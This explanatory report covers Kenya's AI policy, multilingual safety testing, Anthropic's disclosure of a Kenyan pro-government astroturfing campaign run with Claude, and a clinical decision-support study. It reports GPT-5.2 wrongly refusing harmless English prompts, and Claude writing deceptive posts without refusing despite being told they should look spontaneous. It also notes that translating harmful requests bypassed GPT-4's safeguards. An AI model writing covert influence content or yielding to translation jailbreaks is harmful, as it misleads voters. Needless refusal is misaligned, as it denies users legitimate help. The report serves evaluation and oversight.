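Kenya does not appear to have an AI statute in force. An Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 was under public discussion by August, when The Standard listed it among the topics of Mwangi's opinion piece *Health data is Kenya's new land*, but Parliament does not seem to have passed it by early December. In July, the digital ministry was still working on a data governance policy and a policy on AI and emerging technologies, according to ITWeb's *Kenya, US boost digital cooperation*. Any early programme with Anthropic would therefore start under general law, including the Data Protection Act, which can stop a clinic from mishandling a patient's notes but was not designed to set accuracy standards for medical chatbots.

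Kenya is further along with the European Union. In their *Joint press statement* of 16 November 2026, McGrath and Kassait (2026) announced progress towards mutual adequacy, under which each side accepts the other's data protection as good enough for personal data to flow between them. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reports that two years of technical talks have ended but both sides must still adopt formal decisions. Until they do, the existing transfer rules apply.

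The deal would not cover the United States. It could help indirectly if a programme kept its data on European servers, because the clinic would no longer need a special contract to prove that the destination was safe. The patient's consent would still be necessary under the present Act, as would authorisation to send the notes on to the United States.

### What the declaration's clauses add

The clauses add very little for personal data. The Act already binds a foreign company that processes the data of people in Kenya, and no ministry could have waived the company's duties under a statute. Since the declaration is probably not enforceable, a patient whose notes leaked would sue under the Act.

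The clause on public data covers more, because much of the data a government holds, such as soil maps, school budgets and counts of disease cases, is not personal and so falls outside the Act. For this data, the declaration records that cooperation with Anthropic does not weaken Kenya's authority, but it does not settle whether Anthropic could keep a dataset it received for a research project, or sell a product it had improved with one. The separate agreement for each programme would have to settle that.

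The clauses are most useful in negotiations with other American suppliers, whose standard contracts are often governed by the law of a US state. A ministry's lawyer can now reply that Anthropic has already accepted Kenyan law for programme data. How much this helps depends on Kenya's bargaining power, and Kassait was not confident about that. Asked whether the country had enough control over data that foreign companies hold, she answered "It's a yes and no", according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). She blamed dependence on foreign platforms and a shortage of technical skill at home.

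Choosing Kenyan law also does not exempt Anthropic from American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can require American service providers to hand over data they hold, even on servers abroad. A provider can hand over only what it still has, so removing names before sending the notes and insisting on a retention period of a few days may protect a patient in Machakos better than the governing-law clause.

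## Testing AI systems for safety in Kenya

Kenyan data law can protect what a citizen types into a chatbot, but it sets almost no standard for the chatbot's replies. The Joint Declaration's items on research and on AI safety and evaluation could help fill that gap. Kenya has already tested AI systems with other governments, and that work gives a fair idea of what Kenya can do alone and where it relies on others.

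### How a safety evaluation works

Testers start by choosing a harm, such as helping someone commit fraud, and deciding what would count as a bad answer. They then write prompts (questions or instructions for the model), run the model on each one, and grade the replies. Finally, they check the graders, because a wrong grade changes the score as much as a bad answer does.

A model that refused every request would pass a test made up only of dangerous requests, but it would be useless. Good test sets therefore also include innocent requests that resemble dangerous ones. For example, "How do pickpockets choose their victims?" could come from a thief or from someone about to board a crowded minibus. Testers often record separately whether the reply was acceptable and whether the model refused.

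Large tests produce thousands of replies, so testers usually have a second language model grade them and ask people to check its work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a grading error in Kiswahili (Swahili). One reply began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't..."), but the automated grader recorded that the model had not refused. Any Kiswahili speaker would have noticed the mistake. If a model refuses 80 out of 100 dangerous requests and the grader misses ten of those refusals, the published refusal rate is 70 per cent, and the developer may spend weeks trying to fix the ten replies that were already refusals.

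Passing a harmful reply is a more dangerous error than failing a safe one. In the same test, people and the automated grader disagreed most often about replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader frequently passed these replies.

### Why English results may not carry over

Models learn from far more English than Kiswahili. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training, is about 42.6 per cent English and 0.01 per cent Kiswahili. Developers also do most of their safety training and testing in English.

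Zhang and colleagues wrote 4,900 sentence openings in English, such as "A refugee tends to...", translated them into Kiswahili by machine and had two models complete both versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English and never in Kiswahili, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing in either language. The sentences were harmless, so the English refusals were mistakes and Kiswahili users got the better service. But the pattern suggests that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words, such as "Black person", rather than to the sentence's meaning. If so, it may also fail to refuse some harmful requests when they are translated. This experiment did not test that, but earlier researchers got past the safeguards of GPT-4, a much older model, nearly 80 per cent of the time by translating harmful requests into less widely used languages.

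A model may also respond strangely only because the prompt was poorly translated. Google Translate, for example, rendered "mixed-race" word for word, where a Kiswahili speaker would say *chotara*.

Grading adds another source of error. When the same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether social media posts described something stressful, it was right 90.3 per cent of the time in English and 82.3 per cent in Kiswahili. Nobody had checked the translations, which may explain part of the drop. A gap between English and Kiswahili scores can therefore come from the model, the prompts or the grader, and only someone who reads Kiswahili well can tell which.

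### Kenya in the international network

Thigo represented Kenya at the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* lists Kenya as the only African member, alongside Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a later meeting in San Diego, the UK government announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and that Britain would coordinate it.

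The network now works on common methods as well as tests. It presented its first guide for outside evaluators at a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to choose a suitable test, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and keep proper logs.

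Kenya's first documented testing role was in a joint exercise led by Singapore in February 2025. The testers began with 699 English prompts: 251 attempts at jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), 148 about privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Translating these into nine other languages produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model graded the replies. Kenya's team graded the Kiswahili replies by hand and wrote the analysis of them.

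Across the languages, the graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. The result for every language was within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result, but the problems differed by language.

| Language | Human and automated grades disagreed | What the testers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | Up to 31 points between the two models; at least one handled only about half of jailbreaks acceptably |
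| English | 5% or less | Weaker on privacy than the best other language, by 8 to 14 points |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Reasonably safe on the topics tested, but confusion with Mandarin |
| Malay | 5% or less | Warnings followed by partial harmful instructions |
| Korean | 6.7% | About half of jailbreaks handled acceptably by at least one model |
| French | 8.3% | Almost level with English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks |
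| Farsi | 8.9% | Refusals came with poorer explanations than in English |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Warnings followed by partial harmful instructions |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Invented and irrelevant content |
| Japanese | 18.9% | In Japan's own run, jailbreaks beat one model 63.7% of the time, against 26.3% in English |

Kiswahili replies also switched into English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Asked what to do after someone hacks an online tax account, the model explained how to view past transactions. The automated grader marked that reply unacceptable. It would be useless to a Kenyan taxpayer, but it is hard to call dangerous.

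The low rate of disagreement in Kiswahili is weaker evidence than it seems. The Japanese team pointed out that the human graders could see the automated grade before giving their own, which may have influenced them. Most languages also had few graders, and the results come from a single run. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to the current versions of Claude. The kinds of mistake are more useful, because Kenyan testers can look for them in any model.

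In July 2025 the network tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. This time Kenya did more of the design. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote, including phishing and impersonation, out of 79. Kenya also wrote the simulated tools for its tasks, which let an agent try to send a fraudulent message without anyone receiving it.

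Automated grading was much worse here, differing from human grading in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grading model. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Random pass-or-fail grades would disagree with human grades about half the time. A safety score for a Kiswahili agent would therefore mean very little without human checking.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figures on disagreement, also examined how the work was divided in the joint tests. It found no record of Kenya running a model in any of them. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading instructions. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running a model either, so money alone does not explain the division of work, which Kenya may have preferred. The published record does not show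 that Kenya could repeat either test by itself.

Kenya may not get another chance to take part in joint testing through the network soon. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, and the United States did not take part in that exercise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" since the American withdrawal from joint testing. That seems too harsh now that the members have agreed on a guide, but the guide is not a substitute for testing new models in Kiswahili.

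### How well current models know Kenya's languages

Frontier models have improved quickly in Kiswahili. *30-point English-Swahili performance gap with clear language family hierarchy* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison in which the best model scored 70.3 per cent in English and 40.1 per cent in Kiswahili. By November 2026, the best models were scoring above 90 per cent on a different test, built largely from Kenyan school materials.

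*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) presents that newer test, which has 135 questions about the Kiswahili that a primary school literacy teacher needs to know. In one question, the model must say how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in *fedha*, the word for money. The correct answer is one. The researchers tested 121 models on the Kiswahili questions and 119 on a similar English set based on British materials.

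| Model | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model | 94.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash, the best of the very cheap models | 96.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, small enough for a phone or tablet | 91.7% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-4 E2B, also small enough for a phone or tablet | 73.0% | 40.7% |

The experts the researchers consulted thought a trained Kiswahili teacher would score roughly 80 to 90 per cent, although no teachers took the test. The best models may therefore know these facts at least as well as a teacher does. But models that could run on a phone or tablet averaged 24 per cent in Kiswahili, half their English average. A school without reliable internet would be choosing from these models. Even a ministry with reliable internet might pick a cheap model and assume from its English score that it works equally well in Kiswahili.

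The questions are in English, which makes them easier for a model than they would be in Kiswahili. They also test facts about the language, so a high score does not show that a model writes good Kiswahili or refuses dangerous requests in it.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives the company's own results on a general knowledge test in 42 languages. In Swahili, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2 per cent of its English score, Opus 5.5 98.3, Sonnet 5.5 96.9 and Haiku 5.5 94.0. In Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, Haiku reaches 87.0 per cent of its English score. Anthropic ran every model at its highest effort setting, which a ministry might not use because of the cost. The test does not measure safety, and the table does not include Kikuyu, Dholuo or Kalenjin.

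Claude's manner may also change with the language. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes research, published by Anthropic in July, that found Claude warmer in Hindi, more challenging in English and more deferential in Arabic. In Indonesian, it tended to carry out a request without mentioning its uncertainty. If Claude does the same in Kiswahili, a citizen asking about a land dispute could get a confident answer where an English speaker would get a warning to check it. Kenyan testers could measure this fairly easily by asking the same questions in both languages.

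Comparable scores are scarce for Kenya's other languages. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes speech recognition for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, which matters for people who would rather speak to a service than type. The developers used their own test recordings, which they reviewed at several points in the project, and they warn that their results are no substitute for an independent benchmark. The much broader AfroBench test covers 64 African languages, but its makers adapted many of the tasks from English, so a low score may partly reflect the adaptation.

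The declaration's research item has no published subject yet, and these gaps would be a sensible one. A Kenyan university could write questions directly in Kiswahili and Dholuo, include the mixture of Kiswahili and English that people type, and record speakers from several counties. This would give Anthropic test material that its published table lacks, and if the university owned the questions, it could also use them to test other suppliers' models.

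### What Kenya has to test with

Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power, according to Adan and colleagues. The government does not appear to have published the institute's staff numbers or budget. Both joint testing reports list the same four Kenyan contributors, compared with twelve from Singapore in each, so the Kenyan team doing this work is probably small. As recently as August 2025, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* listed the network's other members as having dedicated institutes and called for an African one with access to advanced computing.

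Responsibility is spread across government. Thigo's office belongs partly to the State Department for Foreign Affairs, according to InterMedia. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Cabinet also set up that committee on 30 June 2026, and that its tasks include putting safeguards in place. A committee of ministers can set priorities and find money for testing, but it cannot do the tests. Outside money has supported much of the policy work so far. The Standard reports that German, EU, Canadian and British bodies were partners in developing the national AI strategy.

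Kenya also has expertise outside government. Researchers at the Kenyan firm Qhala, for example, criticised an OpenAI test of medical AI for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western assumptions about care. They did not run any models, and finding out whether AI helps in a real clinic would require evidence from patients.

Kenya could run a basic safety test. Sending 700 prompts to two models gives 1,400 replies. If two people grade every reply and each spends three minutes on it, the grading takes 140 hours in total, or about three and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. The fees for using the models would be small compared with the graders' pay. But companies release new models every few months, and someone has to repeat the work each time, keep the questions up to date and investigate odd results. Kenya's main shortage for basic testing is therefore likely to be money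 for steady salaries. Tests of agents take longer, and examining a model's internal workings requires specialised skills and much more computing power.

Kenya could come to specialise in children's safety. On 17 September 2026, five days before the signing with Anthropic, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Kenya was working with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom on an AI safety declaration. This declaration is separate from the Joint Declaration and focuses particularly on protecting children, which President Ruto had discussed with President Emmanuel Macron of France at a summit in Nairobi. The report does not give the declaration's text, budget or timetable.

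Kenya has taken part in two joint tests, neither of which had a harm category specifically about children. An evaluation for children would need its own definition of a bad answer, because a reply that suits an adult may be wrong for a ten-year-old. It would also need prompts that sound like children wrote them, and many children in Nairobi write in Sheng, a fast-changing slang that mixes Kiswahili, English and other Kenyan languages. Kenyans are better placed than testers in London or Singapore to write those prompts and judge the replies. Kenya could then lead a whole category, including its scoring, which it did not do in 2025. Australia and the United Kingdom have both run models in the joint tests and could help run them for this one.

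Other African countries are also starting to build testing capacity. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that the new centre in Eswatini aims to reduce dependence on outside assessments. If Kenya and the centre shared test questions and graders, each would need fewer specialists of its own.

### Can Kenya test the company that helps it?

Under the declaration, Anthropic might give Kenya's testers free credits, technical training and access to models. It would also be one of the companies whose models they ought to test. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which testers can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their equipment. They add that testers must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue testing over time.

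Anthropic could weaken that independence without threatening anyone, because a tester whose credits are about to run out may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers requires a new application for each project, and its public terms don't explain what researchers may publish. Similar programmes at OpenAI and Google also require researchers to reapply. Training could have a subtler effect, since people who learn evaluation from Anthropic may come to look for the risks that Anthropic already considers important.

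Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and rated only two as highly independent. The African teams behind those two controlled both the design and the resources. Teams that designed the test but relied on others for computing or model access reached partial independence at most. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive because, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, the sample is small and their definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

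There is still a good case for accepting the company's help, because a small institute that refused it all would protect its independence but learn much less. Outsiders can question a released version of Claude, but only Anthropic can let them test a model before release, switch off its outer safety filters or study its internal workings. None of the twelve African projects had documented access to a model before release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to launch it. If Claude gave dangerous advice in Kiswahili, a Kenyan team with early access could report it while Anthropic still had time to fix it. The company's engineers can also explain whether a strange result is a real fault or a mistake in the test.

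Kenya does not have to rely on Anthropic for everything, though. It could pay for ordinary access to Claude and its competitors, and use that to run its basic safety tests. These would continue if the partnership ended, although Anthropic could still close an account that it thought was breaking its usage rules, so the institute would need written permission to send harmful test prompts. Anthropic's help would then go into the deeper tests that nobody can do without it. A separate agreement under the declaration could protect both kinds of work with a few terms:

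- Kenya's testers choose the harms and the models, and they run the same tests on other companies' models.
- Access lasts for several years, and Anthropic cannot withdraw it because of an unfavourable result.
- The testers may publish whatever they find. Anthropic gets a fixed period to correct factual errors and repair dangerous faults, but no veto.
- Anthropic does not train its models on the test questions.
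- Staff learn on software that works with any supplier's model, such as Singapore's Moonshot or Britain's Inspect, both of which are publicly available.

The term on training matters because every test through the API sends the questions to the company that made the model. Lelièvre and colleagues released only 20 of their Kiswahili questions to limit the risk that developers would train on the rest. Kenya could do the same and replace some of its questions each year.

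Grading needs similar care if Claude is one of the graders. Lelièvre and colleagues used three AI graders, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and took the majority verdict. They found that none meaningfully favoured its own company's models. In a safety test, Kiswahili speakers should also grade replies without knowing which model wrote them.

Kenya's testers also need some independence from their own government. The ministries behind the agreement have a stake in its success and may control the testers' budget. Britain has had trouble with this even though its institute is much larger. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticises the British government for setting up the institute without legislation and then changing its mandate twice in 15 months. A law that fixed the Kenyan institute's duties and required it to publish its results would make such changes harder. It would also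 help when the subject is politically awkward. For example, Whitehead noted that Kenya appeared in Anthropic's threat report days before the signing, over an influence operation that used Claude.

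## The Kenyan political campaign that used Claude

Twelve days before the signing in New York, Anthropic disclosed that someone in Kenya had used Claude to fake public support for a government minister. The case appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) dates the report's release to 10 September.

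Nine of the cases are influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic labels the Kenyan one GTG-54004. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal term for people it has caught abusing AI.

### What the operator did

One person, using one account, gave Claude topics, arguments and hashtags. Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts that would pass for the separate opinions of ordinary Kenyans, a practice known as astroturfing.

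Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for energy, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the United Opposition, a coalition against President Ruto, was breaking apart before the 2027 general election. These posts targeted Rigathi Gachagua, Ruto's former deputy, and Uhuru Kenyatta, the previous president. Techweez's *Claude Used to Push Pro-Government Propaganda in Kenya* (2026) reports that both men have grown more critical of the government.

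The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote Kenyan retail brands. Anthropic thinks this fits a common pattern in Kenya, in which agencies pay local influencers to push a message. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) cites a 2021 Mozilla Foundation study of influencers paid to attack Kenyan civil society groups. *Influence for Hire in Africa* (Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz, 2026) describes networks of paid influencers as a defining feature of the continent's electoral politics.

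The operator had decided on the political messages before using Claude, so the model mainly added volume and variety. Fifty posts are easy to recognise as a campaign if they are identical, but not if each is worded differently. At two minutes per post, a person would need an hour and forty minutes to write fifty, while a model can write them almost at once.

Anthropic reports that Claude refused some requests from influence operations in Malaysia and the Central African Republic. It mentions no refusal in the Kenyan case, although the operator told the model that the posts should look spontaneous. A post thanking a minister for lower bills is harmless in itself, and any citizen might want help writing one, so the model has to detect the deception from the instructions. The first joint test did not include political manipulation among its harm categories, so Kenya's safety testers could check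 whether current models detect this kind of deception.

### How Anthropic found the account

OpenAI first warned Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, which presumably means that someone it had already banned was back. Anthropic then looked for coordinated fake accounts in Kenya and found the operation. It removed the Claude account and built automated checks for similar behaviour. A ban does not stop the operator from moving to another company's model, and OpenAI's warning suggests that something similar had already happened.

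AI companies and social networks see different stages of a campaign. Anthropic can see someone drafting the posts, sometimes before anyone publishes them, but it cannot directly see what happens to them afterwards. It relies on public posts, press reports and data from other companies to learn that.

Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but it does not say whether these included any Kenyan authority. It also gives no dates for the Kenyan campaign. Thigo had met Anthropic's chief executive by July, so the company may have known about the case while it was negotiating with Kenya, or it may have found out later.

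### How the Breakout Scale measures reach

The number of posts is a poor measure of a campaign's effect, because fake accounts can add to it by replying to each other. Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message has spread from the accounts that started it. The investigator Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a US think tank.

| Category | How far the message spreads | Example from Anthropic's report |
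|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan posts |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without catching on | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Invented news for rural Bangladesh |
| Four | Into mainstream media | A Russian operation using a radio station in the Central African Republic |
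| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | None |
| Six | It leads to a policy change, violence or other concrete action | None |

The Kenyan campaign was the only one of the nine that Anthropic put in the lowest category. A campaign could publish a lot without getting a high rating. The French agency's network, for example, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers responded to them.

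Ratings can also change. OpenAI (2025) revisited a Category Three rating it had given an operation a year earlier, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

Category One means that Anthropic found no sign of the Kenyan posts spreading. The company also writes that the campaign failed "to reach or influence any real people", which is much harder to establish. Its description of the network seems to include local influencers, who presumably have some real followers. The scale also cannot show whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, because it measures spread, and someone can believe a post without replying to it or sharing it.

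### Who was behind it

The evidence is strongest for what happened inside Claude, because Anthropic had direct access to the account's activity, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic lists fake accounts and websites that other investigators can examine, but it provides no such list for Kenya. The Stack quoted a security consultant who made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic report on a cyberattack, objecting that it gave defenders no technical indicators to work with.

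Anthropic does not know who the operator is. Its introduction to the influence cases refers to "a pro-government operator in Kenya", a description Kagonye repeats in *How Claude AI was misused to amplify praise for CS Wandayi*. The company judges from the posts' tone and hashtags that the campaign was "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition", but reports no evidence of government involvement. Capital FM's account, carried by allAfrica, adds that Anthropic did not establish any government funding.

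These statements are compatible, because "pro-government" describes whom the posts favoured, while involvement would mean that someone in government ordered, paid for or ran the campaign. A party official, an enthusiastic supporter or a marketing agency with an unknown client could have produced the same posts. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to accuse the government, but it does not rule out involvement, because a Claude account would not normally show who paid the operator or what they agreed by phone.

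The report is also unclear about the operator's organisation. Anthropic says it removed "the account and the organization behind it", but also that it has not identified the organisation responsible. The "organization" it removed may be only the customer record that the account belonged to.

Some headlines went further than the evidence. Bwire's (2026) article is headlined *How Opiyo Wandayi Turned Claude AI Into a Political Megaphone*, but Bwire acknowledges in it that nothing shows Wandayi used Claude or commissioned the posts. Whitehead's headline on the Joint Declaration describes Kenya as "named" in the threat report, which could sound like an accusation against the state, although Anthropic accused an operator in Kenya.

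### Responses in Kenya and Malaysia

By early December, neither the Kenyan government nor Wandayi, Gachagua or Kenyatta appears to have responded publicly. No Kenyan civil society group seems to have issued a statement on the case, though several organisations had already warned about AI in Kenyan politics. The most detailed outside comment came from South Africa, in the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). In it, Karen Allen argues that companies and governments must share intelligence to prevent such campaigns, but doubts that they are willing to.

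Opposition politician Eugene Wamalwa had already alleged in February 2025 that the government was using AI-generated letters and photographs to discredit its rivals, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Eugene Wamalwa Claims Govt is Using AI to Target Opposition*. His allegation concerned different material and is not evidence about who ran this campaign.

Malaysia reacted more openly to its own case in the same report. In November, the communications ministry told a member of parliament that the communications regulator was seeking more information from Anthropic and would then decide what to do (Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026)). The Malaysian operation was much larger, with about a thousand fake accounts, and Anthropic linked it to a company in Istanbul. A government can more comfortably ask about foreign interference than about posts praising one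 of its own ministers, but Kenyan members of parliament could put the same question to their government.

### AI and the 2027 election

Kenyans are due to vote on 10 August 2027. The country already had experience of organised political deception online, some of it involving AI:

- In July 2024, a campaign on X used AI-generated images of same-sex couples kissing to discredit anti-government protesters, according to an Amnesty report that The Brief covered.
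- In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a commercial influence operation that used Claude in several countries and promoted political figures in Kenya, among other causes, as the AI Incident Database records.
- That August, the Nation newspaper found a network of X accounts spreading invented stories of violence and road closures when Gachagua returned from the United States.
- Eastleigh Voice's *How artificial intelligence deepfakes, disinformation could shape Kenya’s 2027 elections* describes a fake video in which the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, appears to resign.

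A journalist can disprove the Murkomen video by calling his office, but nobody can disprove an anonymous post whose author claims to be pleased with the electricity bill. Such a post misleads readers about who wrote it and how many real people agree, and they can't check either from the post itself. Investigators need records held by private firms, either account data from the social network or drafting records from the AI company.

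Kenya does not seem well prepared for this. Odongo reports in *Propaganda machine* that bots, fake videos and coordinated campaigns are exposing gaps in election preparations. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, worries about political propaganda on loosely regulated platforms such as TikTok while Kenyan news organisations are short of money.

### What the case means for the partnership

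None of the press reports on the Joint Declaration mentions elections, political campaigning or a duty to report misuse. The item on AI safety could cover election campaigns, but the reports don't indicate that either side intended it to.

The disclosure is a point in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic was already talking to Kenya in July, and its report covers only selected cases, so it could have left out a minor case that might embarrass a future partner. It published the case less than two weeks before the signing, including the minister's name and the phrase "pro-government". In the same report it linked, with high confidence, another operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, so it is willing to blame a government when it thinks the evidence is strong.

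The Kenyan case was a fairly easy test, though. The campaign was small, Anthropic had no finding against the government to report, and the two sides had not yet signed anything. Anthropic would find it harder to publish a report on a large campaign traced to a ministry using Claude under the declaration. The public also cannot know which cases Anthropic decides not to publish.

The more serious concern is that a supplier to the state would also judge the political misuse of its own product. Anthropic writes the rules for using Claude, holds the evidence, decides who was probably responsible and chooses whether to tell the public. If Kenyan ministries become customers, Anthropic could lose business by finding against one of them. Anthropic does face some outside scrutiny, since OpenAI noticed suspicious activity first and reporters can examine public posts. But neither can see what someone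 did in Claude, and OpenAI also wants governments as customers.

Giving the evidence to the Kenyan government would create a different problem, because the president and his allies will be contesting the election. Records of political writing on Claude could include opposition speeches and strategy that broke no rules. Kenya's Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission would be a better recipient, provided that Anthropic sent it only confirmed cases. A written arrangement could require Anthropic to apply the same standard whichever side benefits, and to publish enough account names for independent researchers to check its findings.

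The two sides would also need to agree on timing. If Anthropic exposed a pro-government campaign a week before the election, the announcement could affect the result, especially if the company later had to correct it. If it waited until after the election, people would vote without knowing that someone had tried to deceive them.

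## What AI has done in Kenyan clinics

Health is one of the two sectors the Joint Declaration names, but the press reports mention no product, disease or clinic. The best guide to what a programme could achieve is AI Consult, a tool that clinics in Nairobi have used since 2024. It runs on a model from OpenAI, not Anthropic. Researchers have studied it over tens of thousands of visits and found that clinicians who had it made fewer errors in their written records, but nobody has yet shown that their patients recovered better.

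### How AI Consult reviews a visit

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but no medical degree. One officer may treat a baby's fever, a sprained ankle and a man's chest pain in the same morning.

Penda already had experience with software that guides its staff. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda introduced reminders based on fixed rules in 2019–2020, alongside other efforts to improve care. Within a year, its staff were following national guidelines over 90 per cent of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40 per cent. But the rules covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback when an officer clicked a button. Staff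 used it in only about 60 per cent of visits.

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 needs no click. When the officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to the next, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that summarise the clinical guidelines and give examples of good alerts. After Penda fixed some early delays, the reply took less than three seconds on average. It appears in one of three colours:

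- Green is a tick, meaning that the model sees no problem.
- Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can still overrule a red alert. In one example, an officer saw a red alert and removed an antibiotic that the patient did not need.

Penda had to decide when the AI should interrupt officers. It first considered having the AI check the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

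### The 2025 study with OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 Nairobi clinics. The study covered 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. The software also ran silently for the comparison group, so the researchers could see what alerts those officers would have received.

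A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult, and scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. When two doctors graded the same visit, their scores for the diagnosis were within one point of each other only 69 per cent of the time. Because the doctors did not know which group they were grading, their disagreement probably made the difference between the groups harder to detect rather than creating a false one.

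After a first month in which staff got used to the tool, officers with AI Consult made 16.0 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7 per cent fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so their practical value depends on how common errors were without the tool. The published figures imply that about 345 in every 1,000 visits without the tool had a diagnostic error. A 16 per cent reduction would prevent diagnostic errors in about 55 of those visits and leave them in about 290. The table applies the same calculation to all four parts of a visit.

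| Part of the visit | Relative reduction | Visits with an error per 1,000, without the tool | With the tool | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 278 | 190 | 88 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 349 | 313 | 36 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 345 | 290 | 55 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 566 | 494 | 72 |

In a clinic where only 100 visits in 1,000 had a diagnostic error, the same 16 per cent reduction would prevent 16 errors. The Penda estimate is statistically uncertain, with a range of about 24 to 83 diagnostic errors avoided per 1,000 visits. The treatment score also covered referrals, advice and follow-up instructions, so a treatment error was not always a wrong medicine.

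The tool had much less effect in the first month. Officers left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as in the comparison group, whose officers could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to coach the others, showed officers how they ranked against their peers and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20 per cent, while the comparison group's share stayed at about 40 per cent.

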